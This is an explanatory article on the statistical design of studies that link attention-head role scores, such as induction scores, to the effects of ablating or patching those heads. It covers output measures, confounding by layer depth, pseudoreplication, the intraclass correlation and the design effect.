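# Statistical design of analyses linking attention-head roles to changes in model outputs

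## What is measured when an attention head's role is compared with a change in output?

Attention heads are small units that work in parallel inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. They move information from one position in a text to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations a trained network carries out, often give each head a score for something it appears to do, such as copying an earlier word. They then switch the head off, or replace its output, and record how the model's answer changes. If intervening on high-scoring heads also produces large changes, that looks like evidence that the score tracks a real function.

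A study may test more than a hundred heads on a hundred or more prompts (the texts given to the model), which produces a table with thousands of entries. Many of these entries are related, so treating them as independent can make weak evidence look strong.

### What a head adds to the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position, the transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into logits, one number for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

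A head computes its contribution to that sum in three steps. First, it computes a value vector for every position from the residual stream at that position. It then takes a weighted average of these vectors, using attention weights that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight. Finally, the head multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the product to the residual stream.

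In practice, software does the last step for a whole layer at once. It lays the results of all the heads end to end and multiplies the long vector by one large matrix, the output projection. Elhage and colleagues show that nothing changes if one cuts the large matrix into blocks, one per head:

W · [r₁, r₂, …] = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + …

Here r₁ is the result of head 1 and W₁ is its block of the projection. Each head therefore makes its own contribution, but it has to be isolated before the projection, because afterwards any number in the layer's output can contain part of every head's contribution. GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) removes one of these heads by zeroing its slice of the projection's input. Zeroing a slice of the output would remove a mixture of all twelve heads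 in the layer.

### The role score

A role score measures how strongly a head shows some proposed function. The standard example is induction heads, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines by two properties on a random sequence of tokens that occurs twice in a row. The head attends from a token to whatever followed that token the first time (prefix matching), and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Given "A B … A", it attends to B and makes B more likely to come next. The tokens are random so that a head cannot succeed by attending to words that would plausibly come next anyway.

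The induction score, which many papers call the prefix-matching score, covers only the attention. Write N random tokens twice, and let a(i, j) be the head's attention weight from position i to position j. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the formula as

induction score = 1/(N−1) × Σ a(i, i−N+1), summing over i from N+1 to 2N−1.

The token at position i first appeared at i−N, so i−N+1 is the position just after its first appearance. If N = 4 and the text is A B C D A B C D, the score is the average of three attention weights: from the second A to the first B, from the second B to the first C, and from the second C to the first D. If those weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly over the text so far would still score (1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7)/3, or about 0.17.

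That floor drops as the sequence gets longer. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) averages the score over 40 sequences of 50 tokens, for which the floor is about 0.014. The floor is about 0.0007 for the 1,000 tokens in *Temporal Dependencies*. Olsson and colleagues report that real heads fall on a continuum, with a clear subset far above chance. An analyst can therefore keep the score as a continuous variable and needs a cut-off only to classify heads as induction heads or not.

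The score is an average over inputs that somebody chose, rather than a fixed property of the head. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) computed prefix-matching scores in SpiritLM, a model of both speech and text, on random sequences of text tokens, speech tokens and a mixture of the two. The scores had a similar distribution over heads for all three inputs, but their strength varied with the input. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measure the induction score on ordinary text instead of random strings. They also point out that the score misses "fuzzy" induction, where a head matches on something other than the literal token, such as a rhyme.

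A head can also have several roles. Luger and colleagues examined a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had tied to computing the width of a line of text. The head also linked the two tokens of a year such as 1776, and the pieces of long words. A score for any one of these behaviours would leave out the others.

A head's attention pattern is also distinct from its output. Olsson and colleagues score example heads from a 13-billion-parameter model separately for prefix matching and copying. A head that copies text literally scores 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. Another, which takes part in translation, scores higher on prefix matching, at 0.85, but only 0.20 on copying; they guess that later layers have to process its output further. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) accordingly reports a second measure beside prefix matching,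 the head's direct contribution to the logit of the target token. This measure still describes the model running normally, so finding out what the model would do without the head requires an intervention.

### Ablation and patching

Ablation replaces a head's output with something uninformative, which in zero ablation is a vector of zeros. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) writes zero ablation as a gate, a multiplier on the head's contribution that is normally 1 and is set to 0. Every later layer then receives changed input from the residual stream, so the final change in output includes the head's indirect effects through those layers as well as its direct effect on the logits.

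Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes that average over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. It also describes resample ablation, which instead uses the head's output on another, randomly drawn input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into a reference mean and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If one number in the head's output averages 5.0 but is 5.2 on a given prompt, zero ablation changes it by 5.2 and mean ablation by 0.2, so the two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same head.

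Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". For a single head the procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save the head's output.
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the head's output with the saved one.
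3. Let the remaining layers finish, and see how far the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" have moved.

Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark is. The swap preserves this shared information and changes only what depends on which landmark it is, whereas zero ablation would remove everything the head carries.

The direction of the swap determines what it tests. The clean prompt is the one with the behaviour of interest, and its partner is the corrupted prompt. Putting a corrupted output into the clean run (noising) tests whether the head's normal output is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Putting a clean output into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are asymmetric. If the model needs two heads at once, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising either one alone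 restores none of it.

### Measures of the output

An analysis also needs one number for how well the model did on a prompt. The simplest is accuracy, which is 1 if the model's top choice is the right answer and 0 if not. On a single prompt, accuracy can only change by −1, 0 or 1, and most interventions on one head will leave it unchanged.

Log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, is a finer measure than accuracy. Its unit is the nat. Huang's results for GPT-2 small show why accuracy can miss changes in output. On a task of copying a repeated four-word sequence, the model was right 99.5% of the time, yet its mean log-probability was −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.44. That probability could fall considerably without changing any answer. On small sums, accuracy was 0.0% and could not fall further,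 but the mean log-probability was −7.44 nats, so a further decline could still be measured.

Logit difference suits tasks with one right answer and one natural wrong answer. For the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", Nanda's *Attribution Patching* measures the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A token's log-probability is its logit minus a normalising term that is the same for every token. This term cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another, so the logit difference equals the difference in log-probabilities. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the logit difference as the model's log-odds between the two names.

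Part of a logit difference may be unrelated to the task. In Nanda's example the total is about 3, and a fixed bias in the model shifts it by about 1 in favour of "John" because that token is more common. Nanda pairs each prompt with a copy in which the names are swapped, so that the bias cancels in the average.

The bias is also a reason to be careful with percentages. Suppose the task itself contributes 2 units of logit difference, the bias adds or subtracts 1 depending on which name is correct, and removing a head lowers the logit difference by 1 either way. The absolute effect is 1 unit in both cases. As a fraction of the unmodified logit difference, which is a common way to report it, the effect is 33% when the bias favors the correct name and 100% when it favors the wrong one.

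The choice of measure also changes the results for real models. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, and probability gave more weight to the last token of the subject than logit difference did. Such gaps arise partly because equal changes in log probability can be very different changes in probability. A fall in probability from 0.50 to 0.25 and a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 both lower log probability by 0.69 nats, but they lower probability by 0.25 and 0.01 respectively.

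### The effect D(h,p) and its table

Let Y(p) be the output measure on prompt p for the unmodified model, and let Yₕ(p) be the same measure after an intervention on head h. The effect of the head on that prompt is

D(h,p) = Y(p) − Yₕ(p).

If the log-probability of the right answer falls from −0.5 to −1.3 under ablation, D is 0.8. D is positive when the head helped and negative when the model did better without it.

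Not all published work uses this sign convention. Huang and *Thinking Sparks!* subtract in this order, but *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) takes the patched run minus the clean run, so a helpful head gets a negative value. The sign also flips if the output measure is a loss, where lower is better, and in denoising, where a helpful head raises the score of the run that receives it. A reader comparing two papers has to check the sign convention first.

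With patching, D depends on the partner prompt p′ as well as on p. Méloux and colleagues note that once both prompts are fixed, the effect is something one can compute exactly. There is no measurement error in the usual sense. What varies is the choice of prompts, and for this reason they treat a component's effect as a random variable and not as a fixed property of the component. The quantity that researchers usually want is the population effect, the expectation of D over the prompts and paired prompts that represent the behaviour:

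Δ(h) = E[D(h,p,p′)].

A study estimates this expectation from a finite sample of prompts, most simply with the sample average. Zero ablation uses no partner, so the expectation is over prompts alone.

The table below has three heads and four prompts. All the numbers are invented, and D is in nats.

| Head | Layer | Role score | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
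| A | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.40 |
| B | 5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| C | 9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

There are twelve values of D but only three role scores. Statistical software usually wants the data in long form, with one row per combination of head and prompt, and then the 0.90 of head A appears in four rows. Those are four copies of one measurement. With GPT-2 small and 100 prompts the long table has 14,400 rows and still no more than 144 role scores. A LessWrong post, *statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond*, warns that data in this field are often hierarchical in this way, with groups of related measurements. (One could compute a head's attention separately on each test prompt and so get a role score for every cell, but the usual induction score comes from its own random sequences and has no such detail.)

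The columns also show a pattern, with every head doing best on prompt 3 and poorly on prompt 2. This kind of pattern arises easily because Y(p) is the same in every cell of a column. For example, if the unmodified log-probability on a prompt is −0.05, no intervention can raise it by more than 0.05, because a log-probability cannot exceed zero. D therefore cannot go below −0.05 for any head on that prompt.

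Heads A and B also share a layer, so they read the same residual stream and write back through the same output projection. Real induction heads also cluster within layers. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) lists the five heads of GPT-2 with the strongest induction attention: heads 1 and 5 of layer 5, head 9 of layer 6, and heads 2 and 10 of layer 7. Four of the five share a layer with another head on the list. Heads in different layers can depend on each other too. In the small models that Olsson and colleagues describe, an induction head works only because a head in an earlier layer has copied information about the previous token into each position, so ablating that earlier head can disable induction even if its own induction score is close to zero.

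## What can a correlation between role and effect show?

A study that has a role score and a set of effects for every head will usually correlate the two. The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if high scores tend to go with large effects and negative if they tend to go with small ones. A positive r may suggest that "heads with this role matter more", which could be a claim about heads, prompts or models. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

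### Heads, prompts and models

Most studies compare heads within one model to test whether those with higher role scores have larger effects. This analysis needs one role score and one average effect per head.

One can also ask whether a given head matters more on the prompts where it shows its role more strongly. This requires measuring the role on every prompt, using a measure such as the attention weight the head gives to the relevant word.

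Comparing models tests whether those with more or stronger heads of this kind behave differently from those with fewer or weaker ones. Each model is a single observation.

The answers can have opposite signs. The numbers in the table below are invented. Each cell gives the role measure on a prompt, then the effect of removing the head.

| Head | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
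| A | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| C | 0.7 / 0.9 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.9 / 0.7 | 0.8 / 0.8 |

Across heads, average role and average effect correlate perfectly (r = 1). Within each head, r = −1, because the head has the least effect on the prompts where it shows its role most strongly. This could happen if heads attend most strongly on easy prompts, where other heads can also supply the answer. Pooling all nine cells gives r = 0.80, which describes neither the relationship across heads nor the one within them, and its significance would also be misleading.

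A second model could have the same table, except that every role value is 0.1 higher and every effect 0.2 lower. The correlation within each model is then the same. But the average role is 0.5 in the first model and 0.6 in the second, while the average effect is 0.5 in the first and 0.3 in the second, so the relation across models is negative. A larger model with more heads for the same job might show this pattern, since removing one would change its output less.

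In real models, some heads push the output in different directions on different prompts. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model can copy the false answer or recall the true one, and the paper measured how far each head's output pushed the logits towards either. In Pythia-6.9B, head 5 of layer 24 pushed towards the false answer when the answers were locations and towards the true answer when they were languages. Its average over all prompts was 0.03, but its standard deviation was 0.78. These are direct contributions to the logits, not ablation effects, but averaging hides opposing values in both. An analysis across heads that used this average would treat the head as doing almost nothing.

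Comparisons across models have a more basic problem because there are few models and they differ in many ways. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, counted the heads that copy names in six models and found 71 in GPT-2 XL, 23 in Pythia 12B and 3 in Llama-3.1 8B. An analysis relating these counts to how well the models handle names would have six data points, from models that also differ in size, training data and vocabulary. Vocabulary also affects the count itself, so Elhelo and Geva used a looser cut-off for the Llama models, whose larger vocabularies contain more tokens for the same word.

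### Nobody assigned the roles

The researcher measures each head's effect in an experiment that changes only that head, so any change in the output is due to it. The correlation between role and effect, however, is observational, no matter how carefully each effect was measured, because training has made the heads differ in many ways besides their role. Isolating the role's contribution would require assigning roles to heads at random, as a medical trial assigns treatments.

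The main worry is a confounder, a variable that influences both role and effect and can make them correlate even if neither depends on the other. Layer depth is an obvious candidate. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found that heads sensitive to the specific content of a prompt tend to sit in earlier layers than heads sensitive to its abstract structure. Elhelo and Geva found heads for factual and linguistic relations mostly in the middle and upper layers. Depth can also influence the effect of removing a head, because every later layer can amplify or compensate for the change, and a head in the last layer has almost nothing after it.

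Output size could also explain a correlation between role and effect. Zero ablation removes a head's whole output vector, so it removes more from a head that writes a longer vector. Some role scores also grow with the length of that vector. For instance, a head's direct contribution to a logit difference is the dot product of its output with a fixed direction, so doubling the output doubles the contribution. Such a score could predict ablation effects only because it picks out heads with large outputs. The induction score has no built-in link to output size, because attention weights add up to 1 however large the head's output is.

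*Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) gives some idea of how much size matters. The study ranked the heads of a yes-or-no classifier in three ways and ablated the top six from each ranking. The model lost 161 correct detections when heads were ranked by the direction of their output, 117 when they were ranked by the size of their contribution alone, and 257 when the ranking combined size and direction. Ablating heads chosen by size alone therefore did nearly three-quarters as much damage as ablating heads chosen by direction.

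A large disturbance is not necessarily harmful, though. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov ranked its 324 heads by how well their attention recovered known regulatory links between genes, then zeroed heads starting from the top of the list. The task was to predict which genes respond when an experimenter suppresses another gene. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a gene that responds gets a higher score than one that does not.

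Zeroing the top 50 heads moved AUROC from 0.704 to 0.701, which is within the range of chance. Zeroing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but statistically clear drop. Yet the top-ranked heads changed the model's logits 23 times as much as an equal number of random heads did. The role would therefore seem to matter a great deal if we measured the effect by the change in logits, but not if we measured it by the quality of the predictions.

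An earlier version of this dispute, now mostly of historical interest, was about attention to words rather than the roles of heads. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued that a high attention weight on a word does not show that the prediction depends on that word, partly because very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that alternative weights do not disqualify the original ones, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one wants from an explanation. Serrano and Smith (2019) found that removing words with high attention often changed little. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews their experiments.

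In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured the attention entropy of each head in a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. This entropy is 0 if a head puts all its attention on one item and 1 if it spreads its attention evenly. On a task where the answer was a·b + c, two of the three heads in the first layer had the same entropy, 0.22. Ablating one of them had an effect of 0.076 standard deviations, the largest for any head in the model, while ablating the other had almost no effect. Depth cannot explain the difference, since the two heads are in the same layer. We cannot estimate the overall correlation from one pair of heads, but this pair shows that focused attention does not guarantee an effect.

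### Adjusting for layer

The natural remedy for confounding by depth is to compare heads at the same depth. If all the relations are straight lines, a partial correlation does this using three ordinary correlations. Write R for the role score, E for the average effect and L for the layer number:

r(R, E given L) = (r_RE − r_RL × r_EL) / √[(1 − r_RL²)(1 − r_EL²)]

Suppose role and effect correlate at 0.50, and each correlates with layer at 0.70. The correlation between role and effect, adjusted for layer, is (0.50 − 0.70 × 0.70) / (1 − 0.70²) = 0.01 / 0.51 ≈ 0.02. Almost all of the original correlation came from a shared dependence on layer.

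The formula fails if the relation with depth is curved. Suppose a model has three layers with two heads in each. In the first and last layers, the role scores are 0.1 and 0.3, and both heads have an effect of 0.1. In the middle layer, the scores are 0.7 and 0.9, and both heads have an effect of 0.8. Role and effect correlate at 0.94, even though heads in the same layer have the same effect whatever their role scores. Both variables rise and then fall with depth, so their linear correlations with layer number are zero, and the formula subtracts nothing and returns 0.94.

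Kendiukhov's data provide a real example, though it involves pairs of genes rather than heads. A linear model based on the genes' activity explained 3% of the variance in attention scores, while a more flexible model built from decision trees explained 23%. Adjusting for gene activity with the linear model alone would have left most of the dependence in place.

A safer method is to give each layer its own baseline:

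average effect of head h = baseline of h's layer + β × role score of h + error

The slope β then depends only on differences between heads in the same layer, and the relation with depth can have any shape. In the three-layer example β is zero, as it should be. The price is that the analysis ignores all differences between layers. If the heads with high scores sit in three of twelve layers, the other nine have little to contribute to the estimate. (Another way to hold depth constant is to compare heads with others from the same layers, as Huang does.)

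Adjusting for output size is harder to justify than adjusting for layer. The architecture fixes a head's layer before training starts, so the role cannot have caused it. But the role may affect output size, because training may enlarge the output of a head that does something useful. Adjusting for size would then remove part of what the researcher wants to measure. It seems best to report the estimate both with and without the adjustment. Neither estimate accounts for unmeasured differences between heads, such as how many other heads can do the same job.

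### Brain scores and head effects in 17 models

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, asked whether the heads that most resemble human brain activity are also the heads a model needs. People and models completed sequences that each followed one of eight abstract patterns. After "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", for example, the answer is "risk". The models first saw three solved examples. Pinier and colleagues began with Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, and repeated the analysis in 16 other models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

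They gave each head three scores. The brain score compares the head's outputs with electrical brain recordings (EEG) of people looking at the sequences. For each of the 28 possible pairs of the eight patterns, they computed how much the average brain responses differed. They then computed 28 corresponding numbers from the head's outputs and took the Spearman correlation between the two lists, which uses ranks instead of raw values. The concept score measures whether a head's outputs are similar for prompts that share a pattern, even if one prompt uses English words and another uses German words or symbols.

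The patching score measures a head's effect, not its role. Pinier and colleagues scrambled the patterns in a set of prompts, replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In the 16 additional models, they estimated this rise by attribution patching, which multiplies the change in the head's output by the gradient, the rate at which the probability changes with that output.

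Across heads, the Spearman correlation between brain score and patching score was close to zero in every model. It was 0.03 in Llama-3.1-70B and averaged 0.017 over the 17 models, with a range from −0.017 to 0.077. The correlation between brain and concept scores averaged 0.10 but ranged from −0.20 to 0.33. It was positive in all the Llama models and in the base versions of Qwen, and negative in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen. The sign of a correlation across heads can therefore differ between closely related models.

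They then zeroed heads cumulatively from the top of each ranking and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy after zeroing the same number of random heads. The table gives the largest average accuracy loss beyond that from random removal, and the number of models in which removing heads in ranked order lowered accuracy more than random removal did over the first 30% of heads.

| Ranking | Largest extra loss in accuracy | Share of heads removed at that point | Models with more damage than random |
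|---|---|---|---|
| Patching score | 42.6 points | 12.5% | 17 of 17 |
| Concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% | 17 of 17 |
| Brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% | 15 of 17 |

In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 125 heads with the highest patching scores lowered accuracy from 71.5% to below 25%, which is chance level for four options. Removing heads in order of brain score had about the same effect in that model as removing heads at random. In most of the other models, it was clearly worse than random removal, which is puzzling if brain scores are unrelated to effects.

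Part of the explanation is that Spearman's correlation counts every head equally, and most heads hardly matter. Suppose a model has 5,000 heads, of which 100 matter and 4,900 have tiny effects. A random 30% of the heads would include about 30 of the important ones. Suppose the top 30% by brain score includes 60 of them, and brain score is otherwise unrelated to effect. Removing the top 30% would then do far more damage than removing a random 30%, yet the rank correlation over all 5,000 heads would be only about 0.018.

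The ranks of the tiny effects are also unreliable, which pulls a correlation towards zero. When Pinier and colleagues compared attribution patching with full patching in Llama-3.1-70B, the two methods agreed on 95% of the top 20 heads, but their ranks over all heads correlated at only 0.60.

The interventions also differ. Patching restores one head at a time in a scrambled prompt, while the ablation removes many heads together (about 1,500 in Llama-3.1-70B when 30% are removed) from an intact prompt. If two heads only work as a pair, both would get patching scores near zero, even though removing either one hurts performance.

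The difference may also come from the layers the heads were in. The random sets had the same number of heads as the brain-ranked sets but did not come from the same layers, and heads with high brain scores may be common in layers where removing any head does a lot of damage. Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that layer-matched comparisons would help to separate the effect of layer from that of brain score. The count of 15 out of 17 also overstates the number of independent confirmations, since eight of the models are Llama models or derive from one, eight belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and only Phi-4 is unrelated to the others.

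The same study includes an example of two roles that are correlated without one producing the other. Some heads attend mainly to the repeated elements of a sequence. In Llama-3.1-70B, how strongly heads did this correlated with their concept score at 0.45, and the strongest heads of both types lay between layers 16 and 39 of 80. On their own, these results could suggest that the repetition heads build the representation of the pattern that the concept heads carry.

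Pinier and colleagues tested this by removing the 130 strongest repetition heads. Accuracy fell from 70.5% to 65.0%, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from the outputs of later concept heads on every prompt. The two properties may be correlated only because both are common at similar depths. Heads that attend to the odd one out had an equally recognisable profile, but removing them did less damage than removing random heads. The difference was 14 points when 30% of all heads had been removed.

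### How much depends on the role score

Studdiford and Lupyan's results look more favourable to a link between role and effect, but they scored each head's role by its effect on the output. Their prompts describe everyday situations, such as a painting north of Ali, who then turns around. They wrote some variants that change the content but not the right answer (a mountain instead of a painting) and others that change the relation and therefore the answer (south instead of north). They patched each head's output from a variant into the run on the original prompt and recorded the change in logit difference. A head is content-sensitive if patching from the content variants had the larger effect, and abstraction-sensitive if patching from the relation variants did.

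Correlating such a score with another effect on the same logit difference would be partly circular, because a head with a large output would tend to have high values for both. Studdiford and Lupyan used a different outcome, the correlation between the model's logit differences and human accuracy on the same prompts. Zeroing the top content-sensitive heads reduced this correlation more than zeroing random heads did, and zeroing abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less. The pattern held when they combined results from 15 models.

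Output size is not an obvious explanation, because a large output could push a head towards either end of the ranking. Depth is harder to rule out, because the content-sensitive heads are in earlier layers and the random heads came from anywhere else in the model.

A role can also have the wrong name. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied heads that favour the true answer when a prompt contains a false one. Campregher and colleagues repeated the experiment by multiplying the attention that two such heads in GPT-2 give to the false answer. Multiplying it by 10 raised the number of true answers from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. One would expect this increase if the heads suppress false statements, but also if they suppress copying of any kind, because the answer available for copying was always false.

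To tell the two possibilities apart, Campregher and colleagues put the true answer in the prompt. The same intervention then lowered GPT-2's accuracy to below 70%, so the heads seem to suppress copying in general. On the original prompts, a correlation between role and effect would have been equally strong whichever of the two roles the heads were assigned.

Elhelo and Geva compute the role score from the head's weights, so they don't have to choose prompts for it. They use the weights to work out which tokens the head promotes when it reads a given token. The score for the relation "country to capital" is the share of countries whose capital is among the most strongly promoted tokens. They then run prompts such as "This is a document about England" and calculate the same share from the head's actual output.

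Across the heads of Llama-3.1 8B, the two shares correlated at 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for capitals, but only at 0.49 for products and the companies that make them. For the last letter of a word, the correlation was 0.67 when each head could attend only to that word and 0.36 when it could attend to the whole prompt. These figures support the score as a description of what heads write, but they involve no intervention, so they are not evidence about the heads' effects on the model's outputs.

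To measure effects, Elhelo and Geva zeroed the heads with the highest scores. In Pythia 12B, removing the country-to-capital heads lowered accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0%, while removing the same number of random heads left it at 95%. Accuracy on other tasks was 89% before the country-to-capital heads were removed and 90% after. Because a head's layer and weights are the same for every task, a general tendency for heads in certain layers to matter more cannot explain why accuracy fell on capitals but not on the other tasks. The effects were not always this specific. Removing the heads for comparatives, such as "big" to "bigger", also lowered accuracy on other tasks from 92% to 63%.

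Their correlations for Llama-3.1 8B have p-values of at most 3.9 × 10⁻¹²⁸, where a p-value is the probability of a correlation at least that strong if the true correlation were zero. The model has 1,024 heads, and with 1,024 independent observations, a correlation of 0.36 would have a p-value of about 10⁻³². The reported p-values are far smaller, which is consistent with an analysis that counted every head four times, once for each of the four prompt templates.

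## Why does pooling repeated observations mislead?

Pseudoreplication means treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from separate units. Counting one head four times, once for each prompt template, is a small example. With 200 prompts instead of four templates, the same mistake can give a p-value of 10⁻¹¹ to a correlation that could easily arise by chance. Pooling can also distort the correlation itself.

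### Leaves, voles and rats

The term "pseudoreplication" comes from ecology. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) describes a hypothetical test of whether maple leaves decompose at different rates at two depths of a lake. The experimenter places eight net bags of leaves at a single spot 1 metre down and eight at a single spot 10 metres down. A t-test on the sixteen bags can show that the two spots differ, but not that the depths do, because two spots at the same depth might differ just as much.

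Whether repeated observations count as replicates depends on the claim being tested. Two hundred prompts are replicates for testing whether one particular head affects the output on prompts of that kind. But because all 200 share one head and one role score, they are not replicates for testing whether heads with high role scores matter more.

Taking more samples makes the error worse. In another of Hurlbert's examples, one half of a field has 52 beetles per square metre and the other has 50. Someone sprays one half with a herbicide that doesn't affect beetles, then compares the halves. The chance of a "significant" effect is 6% with 3 samples from each half, close to the nominal 5%, but rises to 42% with 100 samples and 88% with 300. If the experimenter instead sprays small plots chosen at random from the whole field, the chance stays at 5% however many plots there are.

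Pooling a table of heads by prompts most resembles what Hurlbert calls sacrificial pseudoreplication, in which a study has several true replicates but the analyst pools their samples and so discards the information on how much the replicates differ. Hurlbert illustrates this with an invented study of whether foxes affect the sex ratio of voles, in which two of four plots have fox-proof fences. Males make up 63% and 56% of the voles in the two plots with one treatment, and 60% and 43% in the other two. Pooling the 303 voles by treatment gives 61% and 44% males, with p just under 0.05. But 227 of the voles came from the plot with 43% males, so a single unusual plot accounts for the result. A t-test on the four plot percentages gives a t of about 0.9, which is far from significant with two plots per treatment.

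Hurlbert found pseudoreplication in 27% of 176 field studies, and in 48% of those that used inferential statistics. In neuroscience, researchers usually make this error by counting cells from one animal as if each came from a different animal. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) found the error in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*. Another 36% were suspect but gave too little detail to confirm it.

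*What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* examined 200 animal studies with a design closer to the one here. Researchers treated pregnant animals and measured their offspring, so all the pups in a litter shared one treatment, much as all the prompts for a head share one role score. Only 22% of the studies had genuine replication. In 46%, researchers counted pups as replicates or made an equivalent mistake, and the rest were unclear.

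In *Better statistical reporting does not lead to statistical rigour*, Eleftheriou, Giachetti and colleagues (2025) reviewed 345 mouse studies of fragile X syndrome and 300 of neurological disorders in general, and suspected pseudoreplication in the majority of both. They also calculated its effect on a typical experiment with two groups of three animals and six cells from each animal. If the variation among cells within an animal equals the variation between animals, a t-test on the cells gives a false positive 33% of the time instead of 5%. However, Eleftheriou says in The Transmitter's *Sounding the alarm on pseudoreplication* that the error does not necessarily invalidate a result.

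If the effects measured for one head are correlated, the variance of their average depends on that correlation, and an analysis that ignores it will get the variance wrong. Some researchers, however, reject the concept of pseudoreplication. Schank, in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, argues that the concern comes from misunderstandings of hypothesis testing, randomization and statistical independence. Researchers can dispute which claims a given experiment can support, but the variance calculation holds either way.

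### The intraclass correlation

How much pooling exaggerates the evidence depends on how alike the observations from one head are. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this as a share of variance:

ICC = variance between heads / (variance between heads + variance within heads)

It is 0 if knowing the head does not help predict its effect on a given prompt, and 1 if each head's effect is the same on every prompt.

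Lazic illustrates the problem with two rats, each measured ten times, from a population whose true average is 50. The variance between the rats is 83.3 and the variance within them is 16.6, so the ICC is 0.83. Treating all twenty values as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 32.9 to 40.2, which is narrow and misses the true average. Analyzing the two rats' averages instead gives an interval of −46.3 to 119.4, which is too wide to be useful. Narrowing it would require more rats rather than more measurements of the same two.

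Estimating the ICC requires one correction, because the average effects of heads would differ a little by chance even if the heads were identical. The three invented heads, each tested on four prompts, had average effects of 0.70, 0.35 and 0.05 nats. The variance of those averages is 0.106. The variance within heads is 0.078, and averaging over four prompts leaves a quarter of that, 0.019, in the variance of the averages. Subtracting it gives a variance of about 0.086 between heads, so the ICC is 0.086 / (0.086 + 0.078), or a little over 0.5.

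### The design effect

The design effect is the factor by which this resemblance inflates the variance of an estimate. To derive it, suppose every head is tested on the same number of prompts, m, and write the effect as

D(h,p) = a + b × R(h) + u(h) + e(h,p).

R(h) is the role score, and b is the slope the researcher wants to estimate. u(h) covers everything else specific to the head that stays the same across prompts, and has variance U. e(h,p) changes from prompt to prompt and has variance V. The ICC of the variation that the role score doesn't explain is U / (U + V).

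Averaging a head's m effects shrinks e but leaves u untouched, since u is the same every time. Around the line, the true variance of a head's average is therefore

U + V/m.

The pooled analysis assumes m independent values, each with variance U + V, so it expects the average to have variance

(U + V)/m.

Dividing the true variance by the assumed one gives

design effect = (mU + V) / (U + V) = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

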